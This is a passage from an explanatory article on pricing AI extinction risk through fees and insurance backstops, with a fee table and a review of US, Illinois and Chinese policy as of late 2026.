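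A government could still charge developers for extinction risk before any catastrophe happened. The fee would not compensate anyone, but it could fund research, and it would make a dangerous training run more expensive, which might persuade a developer to delay it, make it smaller or do more safety work first. Trout's survey suits this purpose better than insurance does, because it produces a price without relying on past disasters or future claims.

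However, the price would be extremely sensitive to the survey. Valuing each of eight billion lives at $10m, roughly what American agencies use to assess safety rules, gives a total of $80,000tn. Including future generations would raise it much further.

| Chance that a training run causes extinction | Fee |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | $80m |
| 1 in a million | $80bn |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8tn |

The first fee would be negligible for a frontier developer. The second exceeds Anthropic's reported annual revenue, and no company could pay the third. If experts disagreed about whether the chance was one in a billion or one in a million, whether the training run could go ahead would depend on which estimate was used.

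At the higher estimates, a fee would amount to a ban, and the government might do better to prohibit the run openly. An explicit ban would also apply to developers rich or optimistic enough to pay the fee. Fees are more useful where the risk is small enough that society would accept it at the right price, or where a regulator wants developers to weigh a danger still too uncertain to justify a ban.

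### What governments have done

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have created a backstop specifically for AI losses. Leung and colleagues expected such a backstop to be the hardest arrangement to achieve politically in the near term, even though it could cover the largest losses.

The Trump administration has opposed exempting AI developers from liability, which is the closest thing to government reinsurance that developers have reportedly sought. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that Congress should not grant such exemptions, because holding developers responsible for their models is the best way to keep those models safe, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Under a backstop, unlike an exemption, the developer can remain liable while someone else helps to pay. But a program modelled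 on nuclear power would probably cap liability, and Bessent's objection would apply to damages above the cap.

Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* judged in the autumn that competing AI proposals in Congress were unlikely to advance soon. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in November. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) thought voters had given the new Congress a mandate to act on AI but could not yet tell what form the legislation would take.

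States have started to collect some of the information a backstop would need. Illinois now requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, under a law signed in July. CSIS wants a national database of AI incidents before Congress sets the terms of any backstop. Reporting would be voluntary for routine failures and mandatory for severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

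China has gone further in using public policy to expand insurance. According to CSIS, guidelines from March 2026 call for a national system of risk reserves to support specialised insurance in priority technology sectors, beginning with pilots in three regions. A state-controlled insurer already sells policies for copyright and reputational claims over AI-generated content. The guidelines are meant to speed up technology adoption, so they are a better precedent for public support of insurance than for using that support to make developers safer.
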